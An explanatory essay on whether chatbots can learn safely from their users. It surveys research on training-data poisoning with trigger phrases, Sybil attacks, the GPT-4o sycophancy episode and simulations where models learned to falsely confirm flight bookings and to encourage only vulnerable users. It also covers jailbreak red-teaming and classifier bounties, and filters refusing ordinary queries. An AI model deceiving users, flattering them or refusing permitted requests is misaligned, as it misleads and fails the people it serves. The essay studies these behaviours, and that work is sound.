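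In the largest experiment of its kind, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the common assumption that a very large number of honest examples would cancel out the effect of a few bad ones. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added a small number of corrupted documents to the training data, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular trigger phrase.

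The attack failed with 100 bad documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the bad documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. An attacker needed about as many bad examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000.

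The likely reason is the same as in the voting example. Honest text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so nearly all the model's evidence about how to respond to it comes from the attacker. The honest data would outweigh the attacker's only if it also covered that phrase.

Souly and colleagues tested narrow kinds of misbehavior and did not check whether the damage would survive a company's full safety training. Further training on clean data reduced the damage in some experiments. An attacker had also written the documents in full, whereas someone who only rates a chatbot's replies has less control over what the model learns.

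Hillel and colleagues, who studied attackers who could use only prompts and ratings, also found that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data. In one test, they mixed 100 bad ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model then chose a false news headline over a true answer 73% of the time, up from 34%.

But these were multiple-choice questions. When the model had to answer in its own words, invented facts and false news rarely appeared unless there was a lot of bad feedback. Even when half of 10,000 examples were bad, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Making the model write insecure code was much easier. It did so in 60% of open-ended tasks after far fewer bad ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing habit is easier than introducing a new fact. If so, trolls would find it easier to make a chatbot ruder than to teach it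 a false claim, such as that the mayor went to prison.

Other research suggests that the share of bad data sometimes matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on innocent-looking examples that gave them a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. Using 2,000 bad examples out of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40% of the data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites a proof that an attacker may need many bad preferences to mislead a model trained on a fixed set of preferences.

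These results may differ because the attacks had different aims. An attacker who wants the model to react to one rare phrase has little to outweigh, because almost no honest data contains that phrase. Changing the model's general attitudes is harder because the attacker has to outweigh all the honest data. If this explanation is right, a large number of honest users would protect a chatbot's overall character fairly well, but not its responses on every obscure topic.

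More worryingly, *Phantom Transfer* found that none of 11 defenses that examined the training data reliably stopped the attack. One used a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked, and another had a model rewrite every example. The attacker supplied all the training examples in the main experiments, which no ordinary user could do. Still, the result undermines the hope that good enough screening could make any collection of conversations safe. Draganov and colleagues recommend also tracking where data came from and examining the model after training.

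### Reputation and fake accounts

A chatbot can give more weight to accounts that have been reliable for a long time. This makes attacks harder, because a new account has little influence and an attacker needs months to build one that has more. The method also works better for conversation than for voting, since most people talk to a chatbot about many things and leave a long record.

The main difficulty is that one person can open many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that a reputation score cannot resist this attack if it treats all accounts alike. An attacker can create fake accounts that praise each other in the same pattern as the honest ones, and a score based only on this pattern must rate both sets equally. Some scores can resist the attack if they start from accounts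 that the operator already trusts. Even these can fail when attackers buy old accounts or persuade real users to vouch for fake ones.

Open systems attract fake accounts in large numbers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public system for rating AI agents on several blockchains, where anyone can create an identity. On the worst affected blockchain, the study flagged 96.3% of the feedback as coming from fake accounts. A chatbot company could keep out most fake accounts by asking for a phone number or a payment, but this would also exclude some honest people.

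Scoring users by reputation also conflicts with privacy. When a user rates a conversation, Anthropic stores the conversation and rating detached from the user's identity. This protects the user but leaves no history from which to compute a trust score. A company could compute the score before deleting the identity, but if it discovered an attack a year later, it would have a hard time finding the attacker's other contributions.

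### Limiting each user's influence

An operator can also limit any one user's influence on the model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who misreport their preferences to get the model they want. They proved that with an existing training method, one such rater can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about.

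Using the median instead of the average limits how much one extreme user can shift the result. If five users rate their preference for a style as 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22.4 but the median is 3, and the median stays at 3 even if the last user says a million. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues designed a training method around this idea. Under certain assumptions, it leaves raters little reason to lie, and it approaches the best possible result as the numbers of raters and examples grow.

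Making lying completely pointless reduces the benefit to raters much more. In the worst case, any method that achieves this provably gives *k* raters only 1/*k* of the benefit the best model would give them. The reason comes from voting theory, where a rule nobody can manipulate must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Neither is sensible for a chatbot with a million users, so its operator has to accept some manipulation.

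The median also fails when hostile users are the majority, as they are among the 1,200 people who rate the mayor's nickname. Attackers may not need to vote on their target directly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied public rankings in which people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Using over 100,000 real votes, they calculated that adding dishonest votes, less than 2% of the total, could move many models up two or three places, partly through comparisons that did not involve the favored model. These rankings affect companies' publicity and funding, so the attacker might be a well-funded business.

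### A few judgments that nobody can vote on

The problem becomes much easier if the operator has a little information it knows to be correct. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved this for a crowd in which only a fraction α of the raters are reliable and the rest may conspire. When α is below one half, ratings alone can't identify the reliable raters, because the others can imitate their behavior exactly while favoring different items.

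But the honest raters roughly agree with each other, so they form a large group. If α is the fraction of raters who are honest, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large. With 200 honest raters and 1,000 hostile ones, α is 1/6, so the operator has at most six groups to choose between and can check each against a few judgments of its own. The number of judgments it needs hardly depends on α and does not grow with the number of raters or items. That number grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the amount of error the operator will tolerate, so halving the error takes about four times as many judgments.

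This is the strongest theoretical result in the optimists' favor, because it means people don't have to check everything, even when most raters are hostile. But the system must assign items to raters at random, and the guarantee covers only the average quality of the items it accepts, so a single lie about the mayor among thousands of good lessons could fit within the permitted error.

Practical defenses use the same idea. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels to correct a reward model that has learned from noisy feedback. In selected examples, models trained with the corrected rewards refused jailbreaks that succeeded against models trained with ordinary rewards. *Bait* (2026) checks the source of the feedback by mixing deliberately harmful replies with the model's own. If the source prefers the harmful ones, training penalizes the model for learning from it. The method is for automated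 rewards, and using it on the public would mean showing harmful replies to honest users.

Someone has to supply the trusted judgments, which the middle reading of the forecast easily allows. On the strict reading, developers could perhaps supply them once, before release, as part of the learning procedure. That might work for insults, which change slowly, but not for news. A bot could look for news on a trusted website, but it would then rely on that site's editors.

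### Tests and rollback

An operator that can't keep out every bad lesson can still test each new version and go back to the old one if the new one fails. The tests must use questions that never enter the training data, so that users can't influence the answers.

Testing a model on a fixed set of tasks works well for catching obvious damage. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night and tested them this way. In one part of the study, three of five models collapsed after learning from the first night's accepted attempts, and an operator who looked at the scores in the morning would have noticed. The simulated users there were polite rather than hostile, but the collapse shows how quickly bad training examples can ruin a model.

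Narrow damage is much harder to find. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, corrupted models behaved normally unless the trigger was present. If an attack affects one question in a million, a test of 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of including an affected one. Testers can improve those odds by choosing topics that have recently attracted unusual numbers of ratings, since a coordinated group would show up there. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods that look inside a model for signs of poisoning after training. These methods need access to the weights, which an operator has, and again a small set of clean data.

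How much a rollback loses depends on how soon the operator notices the attack. A bot that updates every five hours produces about 34 versions in a week, so an operator who discovers a week-old attack must discard all of them, including what the bot learned from honest users that week. If the operator has kept the conversations and knows which accounts took part in the attack, it can retrain the bot without those accounts' conversations. This takes computing time but preserves most of what honest users taught the bot.

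On the strict reading, the bot would have to decide on its own when to roll back to an earlier version. An automatic rule could trigger a rollback whenever test scores fall or complaints rise sharply. But hostile users can complain too, as Chkroun and Azaria foresaw with Safebot. A group that failed to teach the bot anything could still trigger repeated rollbacks and keep it from learning from anyone else.

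## Whether well-meaning users teach the right lessons

Even a chatbot that recognized every hostile user could learn bad lessons from well-meaning ones. People rate replies by what they like and what they can see, and a reply that pleases them may be false or bad for them.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose a man sincerely but wrongly believes that the mayor once went to prison, and asks a chatbot to help him write to the local newspaper about it. The chatbot could tell him that she has no criminal record and that he should drop the letter, or it could praise his public spirit and write it for him. If he gives the second reply a thumbs-up, he does so in good faith, because he thinks the letter is true. But training pushes the model toward replies that get better feedback, so his rating would push it toward the worse reply.

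Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer fits a reward model to people's choices between replies, then trains the chatbot to score well without moving too far from its earlier behavior. In an idealized version, a reply that had probability *π*₀ before training and earns reward *r* ends up with a probability proportional to

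*π*₀ · exp(*βr*),

where *β* is how hard the training pushes. Suppose users choose the flattering reply over the accurate one 60% of the time. A standard reward model then scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. A model that flattered such users 20% of the time before training would do so 27% of the time at *β* = 1 and 65% at *β* = 5. If 60% of users had preferred the accurate reply, the same training at *β* = 5 would have cut flattery to about 3%.

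The effect also depends on how often the model flattered users before training. A model that did so only once in a thousand times would still do so less than 1% of the time after the stronger training. Sycophancy is therefore most likely to grow where the model was initially unsure.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies to each of those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen replies agreed with users' mistakes more often. On the other questions, the same procedure made replies more truthful.

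They also conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate replies to their own questions, because the person who holds a misconception also rates the answer. When a chatbot learns live from users' ratings, users are always rating replies to their own questions. Nobody had tested the conjecture directly when it was published.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker bias toward agreement than is usually reported. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three collections of human choices between replies and graded how far each reply agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous models, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

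On invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew from about 9 percentage points to 23. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values and drew on annotators in five countries, the gap was −2, meaning that people slightly preferred the reply that pushed back. The collections differ in their questions, instructions and raters, so this comparison doesn't settle the conjecture. But it suggests that a developer can reduce the bias by choosing whom to ask and how, which a bot that learns directly from its own users cannot do.

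Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the users' preference. As with filtering feedback, the difficulty is recognizing that a claim is false.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

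On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

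Suppose, as an invented example, that the accurate reply about the mayor scores 1 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the accurate reply wins by 0.88 to 0.66. If only the weights change, so that the two signals count equally, the accurate reply loses by 0.70 to 0.75.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It is still the best-documented case of user feedback making a major chatbot worse, and the company had good reason to prefer a different explanation.

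OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. That trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so, much like the new reward, it favored a model that had learned to please people.

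OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch if the model behaves badly, even when user trials look good.

This was batch retraining with human approval, and the approval process failed to catch the problem. But people at the company noticed it within days, and they had an older model to return to. On the strict reading of the forecast, the bot would have had to discover the problem from its users' positive feedback. If it updated every five hours, it would also have trained on that feedback about ten more times during the two days OpenAI spent watching. The strict reading would also have prohibited OpenAI's first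 remedy, which was to add new written instructions to the system prompt.

### Models that learned whom to deceive

Researchers had seen worse in simulations five months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most experiments used the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which had already had safety training.

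In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to say that it had booked the flight. The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot started talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This behavior is harder for a filter to catch because it resembles ordinary advice.

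In another scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When the researchers made only 2% of users behave this way and had the rest reward sensible advice, the model learned to recognize the 2% from their background details and encouraged only them.

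The sensible 98% of users gave no protection because a model can answer different people differently, and they never rated its replies to the other 2%. Similarly, honest users in the voting example rarely rated replies about the mayor's nickname. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, although no attacker was involved here.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, and they showed no difference for the model that targeted 2% of users. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the test scores.

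These were small models by today's standards, although the problem also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, and the researchers admit that some of their reactions were unrealistic. In the main version of the 2% experiment, the background details also included an explicit statement that the vulnerable users were gullible, though the result held without it.

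Evidence from real users has since supported part of the worry. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning the assistant risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations more favorably than conversations in general. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show whether the same users would have liked a better reply even more.

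Memory can also give a model the personal details it needs to adapt to a susceptible user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. No training took place, so even a frozen model with memory has this weakness. Models have been shown to learn to single out vulnerable people only in simulations, and neither study found a commercial chatbot that had done so.

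### What a complaint is worth

If praise is unreliable, a developer might learn only from complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested this in July 2025 with conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, where people were mainly trying out and comparing models. Late in long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The feedback seldom followed a refusal, so people were mostly objecting to poor answers, and their complaints gave information about what they wanted.

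The complaints were less useful for training. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that people had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone. Then they trained smaller models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. For Vicuna, a model with seven billion weights, training on rewrites that used WildChat complaints instead of the request alone raised the score on 80 short test questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On a test with longer and more complex requests, using the complaints lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 Vicuna scored with no extra training.

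One explanation the researchers offer is that complaints teach a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which does harm when the request is already clear. Even a sincere complaint can be a bad general lesson. If one person says "shorter, please" about a recipe, a model could learn to shorten legal advice. Still, the gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues got from WildChat show that the noise doesn't make learning impossible.

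### Learning every night for up to a year

Most of these studies measure one round of training or a few. Kongsilp tested what happens when a model learns every night from the previous day's work, so that small errors of judgment can build up. The study ran 127 "lives", each starting from a copy of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. During the day the model did 30 tasks for simulated users. A judge then chose which attempts it should learn from, and at night the system trained an adapter on them, mixing in recent lessons to limit catastrophic forgetting. Regular exams tested the model on tasks it had never practiced.

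Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the chatbot had to find and buy what a customer described. Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge. The last was a "feedback sense", a separate frozen model that received the customer's request and reaction but not the chatbot's purchase.

| Judge | How it chose the lessons | Average exam score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
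| Stated verdict | The customer's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the customer's words | 23.1 |
| Feedback sense, version 1 | The reaction of customers who spoke plainly | 39.7 |
| Feedback sense, version 2 | The reaction of more realistic customers | 22.5 |
| Feedback sense, version 3 | As version 2, but only if the verdict was clear | 45.1 |
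| No learning | – | 14.2 |

The scores, out of 100, come from several experiments with different customers and settings, but the true-outcome judge reached 62 or 63 in each.

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. Those that were given only their own steps averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two. Kongsilp let five models that were also given the customer's words continue for a year. They averaged 5 at the end, and three scored zero. A model judged by the true outcome was still at 61. Adapters designed to protect old learning did not prevent the decline, so forgetting is probably not the main cause.

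The second feedback sense failed because its customers were polite. One wanted men's loafers, and when the model gave up without buying any, the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The feedback sense gave this reaction full marks, so the model trained on its own failure. This explains the overnight collapses mentioned earlier. Each of the three models had learned from one to three conversations in which it gave up, scored between 0 and 3 on the next day's exam, and never recovered. They had stopped buying anything, so they had almost nothing but failures to learn from, and polite customers kept thanking them for those failures.

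Kongsilp built the third version to check first whether the reaction gave a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

Four of the five models with this judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They got about two lessons a day, while models with the true-outcome judge got about 20. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

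Interpreting users' feedback correctly didn't help when the users didn't know what had happened. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test, the customer cannot see the company's database. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights and sincerely thanked it, even though it had failed to do so. The third feedback sense interpreted the thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures of this kind. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the 1.7-billion-weight models completed fell from 23% to 4%. The false flight confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiments exploited the same ignorance, but in τ²-bench customers could be mistaken without being deceived.

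Learning only from real successes did not fully work either. On τ²-bench, the larger models' overall score fell from 23% to 13% when success was judged by the true outcome. About three quarters of their lessons were about airlines, where they succeeded most often. They got better at airline tasks and worse at telephone support, which they never practiced.

Across 97 of the two-week lives in WebShop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a collapsed model can only produce failures. The first night is better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 models that learned through a feedback sense, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those had final scores of 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned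 anything.

All the customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in WebShop. The third feedback sense also had an advantage there, because its instructions included an example very like the give-ups that the second had misjudged. The skill being learned was narrow. Before training, the models bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A much larger model would probably not forget how to shop after one bad night of training, and it might judge its own work better. But its size wouldn't help it learn from a customer who doesn't know that the flights are still booked.

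### Sorting the feedback first

The optimists' best reply is to treat different kinds of feedback differently. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to split each message into separate points and compare each one with the original request. Suppose a user says that an explanation contains a factual error, asks for an analogy with a kitchen, and wants a poem about something else. Correcting the error is a "Fix", because any good answer must be free of it. The analogy is a "Spec", a refinement that suits some situations but that a good answer could omit. The poem is "Null", because it teaches the model nothing about explanations.

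The method trains two adapters. The first makes each Fix part of the model's normal behavior, using a variant of Kleine Buening and colleagues' technique. The second takes a request and a draft answer and either leaves the draft unchanged or proposes a refinement of the kind it learned from Specs. As a result, one user's preference for kitchens doesn't become the default for everyone.

With simulated feedback, a model with eight billion weights improved from 49.2 to 55.9 on a combined benchmark, compared with 49.6 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' original method. With feedback from real conversations, a model with 14 billion weights gained 3.8 points on a test of following instructions and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its general knowledge stayed about the same. When Li and colleagues sent Fixes and Specs through the same adapter, the score for following instructions dropped by about two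 points, so separating the two helped.

Li and colleagues counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to change. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97% of tasks, but real users did so on about 50%. Results from simulated users may therefore overstate how fast a public chatbot could learn.

The method handles the problem of the recipe and the legal advice fairly well. It should also avoid learning from users who politely give up, because "thank you so much for trying" contains no request for change. But it can't learn from a failure that nobody complains about, so it would never detect the uncancelled flights.

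It offers less protection against sincere mistakes. If the chatbot tells the man that the mayor has no criminal record and he insists that she does, his message looks like a factual correction and would count as a Fix, the kind of lesson that changes the answers everyone gets. The model might reject the correction if it already had the facts, but then the feedback would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues did not measure sycophancy and tested at most two rounds of learning.

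Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a purchase, canceling a booking or repeating a request. Politeness affects actions less than words, and a failure that the customer couldn't see at first may become apparent later. This could work well for shops and airlines, but in open conversation the consequences usually happen where the chatbot can't observe them. If the newspaper refuses to print the man's letter, the chatbot will find out only if he comes back to complain, and he may well blame the newspaper instead.

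## Whether a trained model withstands hostile users and odd cases

On the loose reading of the forecast, a chatbot only has to cope with people who try to manipulate it in conversation and with innocent people who ask something odd. It doesn't have to learn from its users.

### Learning from paid attackers

Developers can prepare a system for trolls before release by paying people to act like them. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues tried this three years after Tay, in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), on a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive. They borrowed the procedure from work on writing secure software.

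The researchers built the classifier by training a language model on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. Workers could score up to five points a round, with two tries at each point so they could learn from a failed attempt. The researchers collected 1,000 successful attacks, trained a new version on most of them, and let people attack that version.

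Workers trying to fool the classifier averaged 4.56 points out of 5 against the original version, 2.56 against the first retrained version and 1.6 against the second. The original had done well on an ordinary test with Wikipedia comments, but that test didn't show how easily people could fool it.

The attacks also became subtler. When workers wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18% of the messages contained swear words. By the third round of attacks, only 1.2% did. Attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and insults that take some knowledge of the world to understand.

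For comparison, Dinan and colleagues trained another classifier on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of the messages it flags that are in fact offensive. On attacks from all three rounds, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6 and the one trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8.

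Three rounds of fixing made the classifier harder to fool, but the share of flagged Wikipedia comments that really were offensive fell from 85% to 71%. The training also helped mainly against the kind of attack that people had already tried. When the researchers let workers add a line to an existing conversation, the average score rose again to 2.89, because a remark like "yes, do it" can be friendly or terrible depending on the question before it.

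This is a form of learning from hostile users, and it works, but the workers were only pretending to be hostile. They told the researchers which messages were offensive, so every successful attack was correctly labeled. Real trolls may supply the wrong label, like the gaslight trolls in SafetyMix, so a developer who repeats the process with them needs a person or a program to recognize successful attacks.

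### How long it takes to break a model

Companies now use the same loop on large language models. The attackers are red teams, who try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. One of the most experienced red teams belongs to the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In early tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, four models gave harmful answers in 90–100% of cases when testers repeated basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The institute's red team later timed its search for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a field. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the better protected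 one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts how the lab's team still needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. With another chatbot, a program sent thousands of prompts until the model complied.

The time also depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, describes a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological questions but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A troll who wants a chatbot to praise Hitler would probably need closer to ten minutes, since developers have concentrated their defenses on weapons and hacking.

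Robustness varies as much between companies as between subjects. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. For Grok, $58 covered every field tested. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood several hundred thousand prompts, and FAR.AI estimates that breaking either this way would cost more than $14,000.

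These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's own toolkit. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left some attacks out of the test, so the two strong models may have weaknesses it missed.

The two weak models matter most for public safety, because an attacker can choose which model to use. But the forecast is only about whether anyone can build a robust chatbot, so the strong models matter more here.

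### Filters under attack

The most detailed public trials test filters that Anthropic places around Claude. People write a constitution that describes which questions about weapons are acceptable, and developers train a classifier on artificial conversations based on it. The classifier then stops exchanges that look dangerous. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

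That system had one filter for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers could disguise a request so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked suspicious by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was safer but used 50% more compute.

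To save money, they added a small model that screens everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. It uses the numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while writing its answer. If ψ stands for those numbers, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

*p* = σ(*w*·ψ + *b*),

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, and training on examples sets *w* and *b*. This takes almost no extra computing. When the estimate is high, which happens in about 5.5% of exchanges, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores.

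Anthropic tested each version by recruiting attackers and offering bounties. The attackers had to find one method to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious break if it worked on more than five of the eight questions and produced at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Filter | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per million attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (prompt and answer filters = 100) |
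|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small model, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the last version. The one serious break took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

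The cost clearly fell, but the fall in serious breaks is less certain than the table suggests. If the last version had been only as strong as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The trials also used different Claude models, bounties and questions. The improvement is probably real, but the last version's result rests on a single break.

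Some attackers are more dangerous than bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

However, a successful attacker may not get the full benefit of the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two of the disguises that attackers use. Its accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. That loss would matter to an attacker who needs correct chemistry, but not to one who wants a racist joke.

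### What the model does without its filter

The loose reading allows filters, where a second program handles hostile users by cutting the chatbot off. Someone who predicted that chatbots would learn to handle these users might not count that as success, so it helps to know how much of the resistance comes from the model itself.

The evidence suggests that much of a chatbot's resistance to hostile users comes from defenses built for that purpose. *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the 40-fold improvement to deliberate investment in separate classifiers or extra training against attacks, not to models becoming more capable in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the strength of the classifier matters more than which model it guards.

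Anthropic offers the same model in two versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply to use it. Anthropic would not need two versions if it trusted the model to decide for itself what to tell strangers.

Better judgment in conversation wouldn't entirely remove the need for hand-written rules. A security engineer and a criminal can ask for the same code in the same words, and even a skilled chatbot can't tell which of them is typing. Anthropic deals with this by checking who the customer is. A troll who wants an insult is easier to handle, because the bot can refuse no matter who is asking.

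The linear probe is a filter, but all its information about chemistry and language comes from the chatbot's own computations. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, it missed only about 1.4%, nearly as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The chatbot therefore already contained the information needed to recognize those attacks, but it answered anyway. Training might get the chatbot to act on that information, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest tying the probe's signal more closely to how the chatbot writes its answers.

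### Innocent people who get refused

A filter can stop every attack by refusing everything, so its false alarms matter as much as its misses. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, asking "What is protein?" switched the user to a weaker model. Within days the same question got a normal answer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, estimated that roughly 5% of ordinary queries set off the filters.

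That is a hundred times the 0.05% in Anthropic's trial, but the trial covered only weapons of mass destruction, while Fable's filters also cover hacking, a wide range of biology and the development of rival models. Fable was also much better at hacking than earlier public models, so Anthropic preferred to err on the side of blocking.

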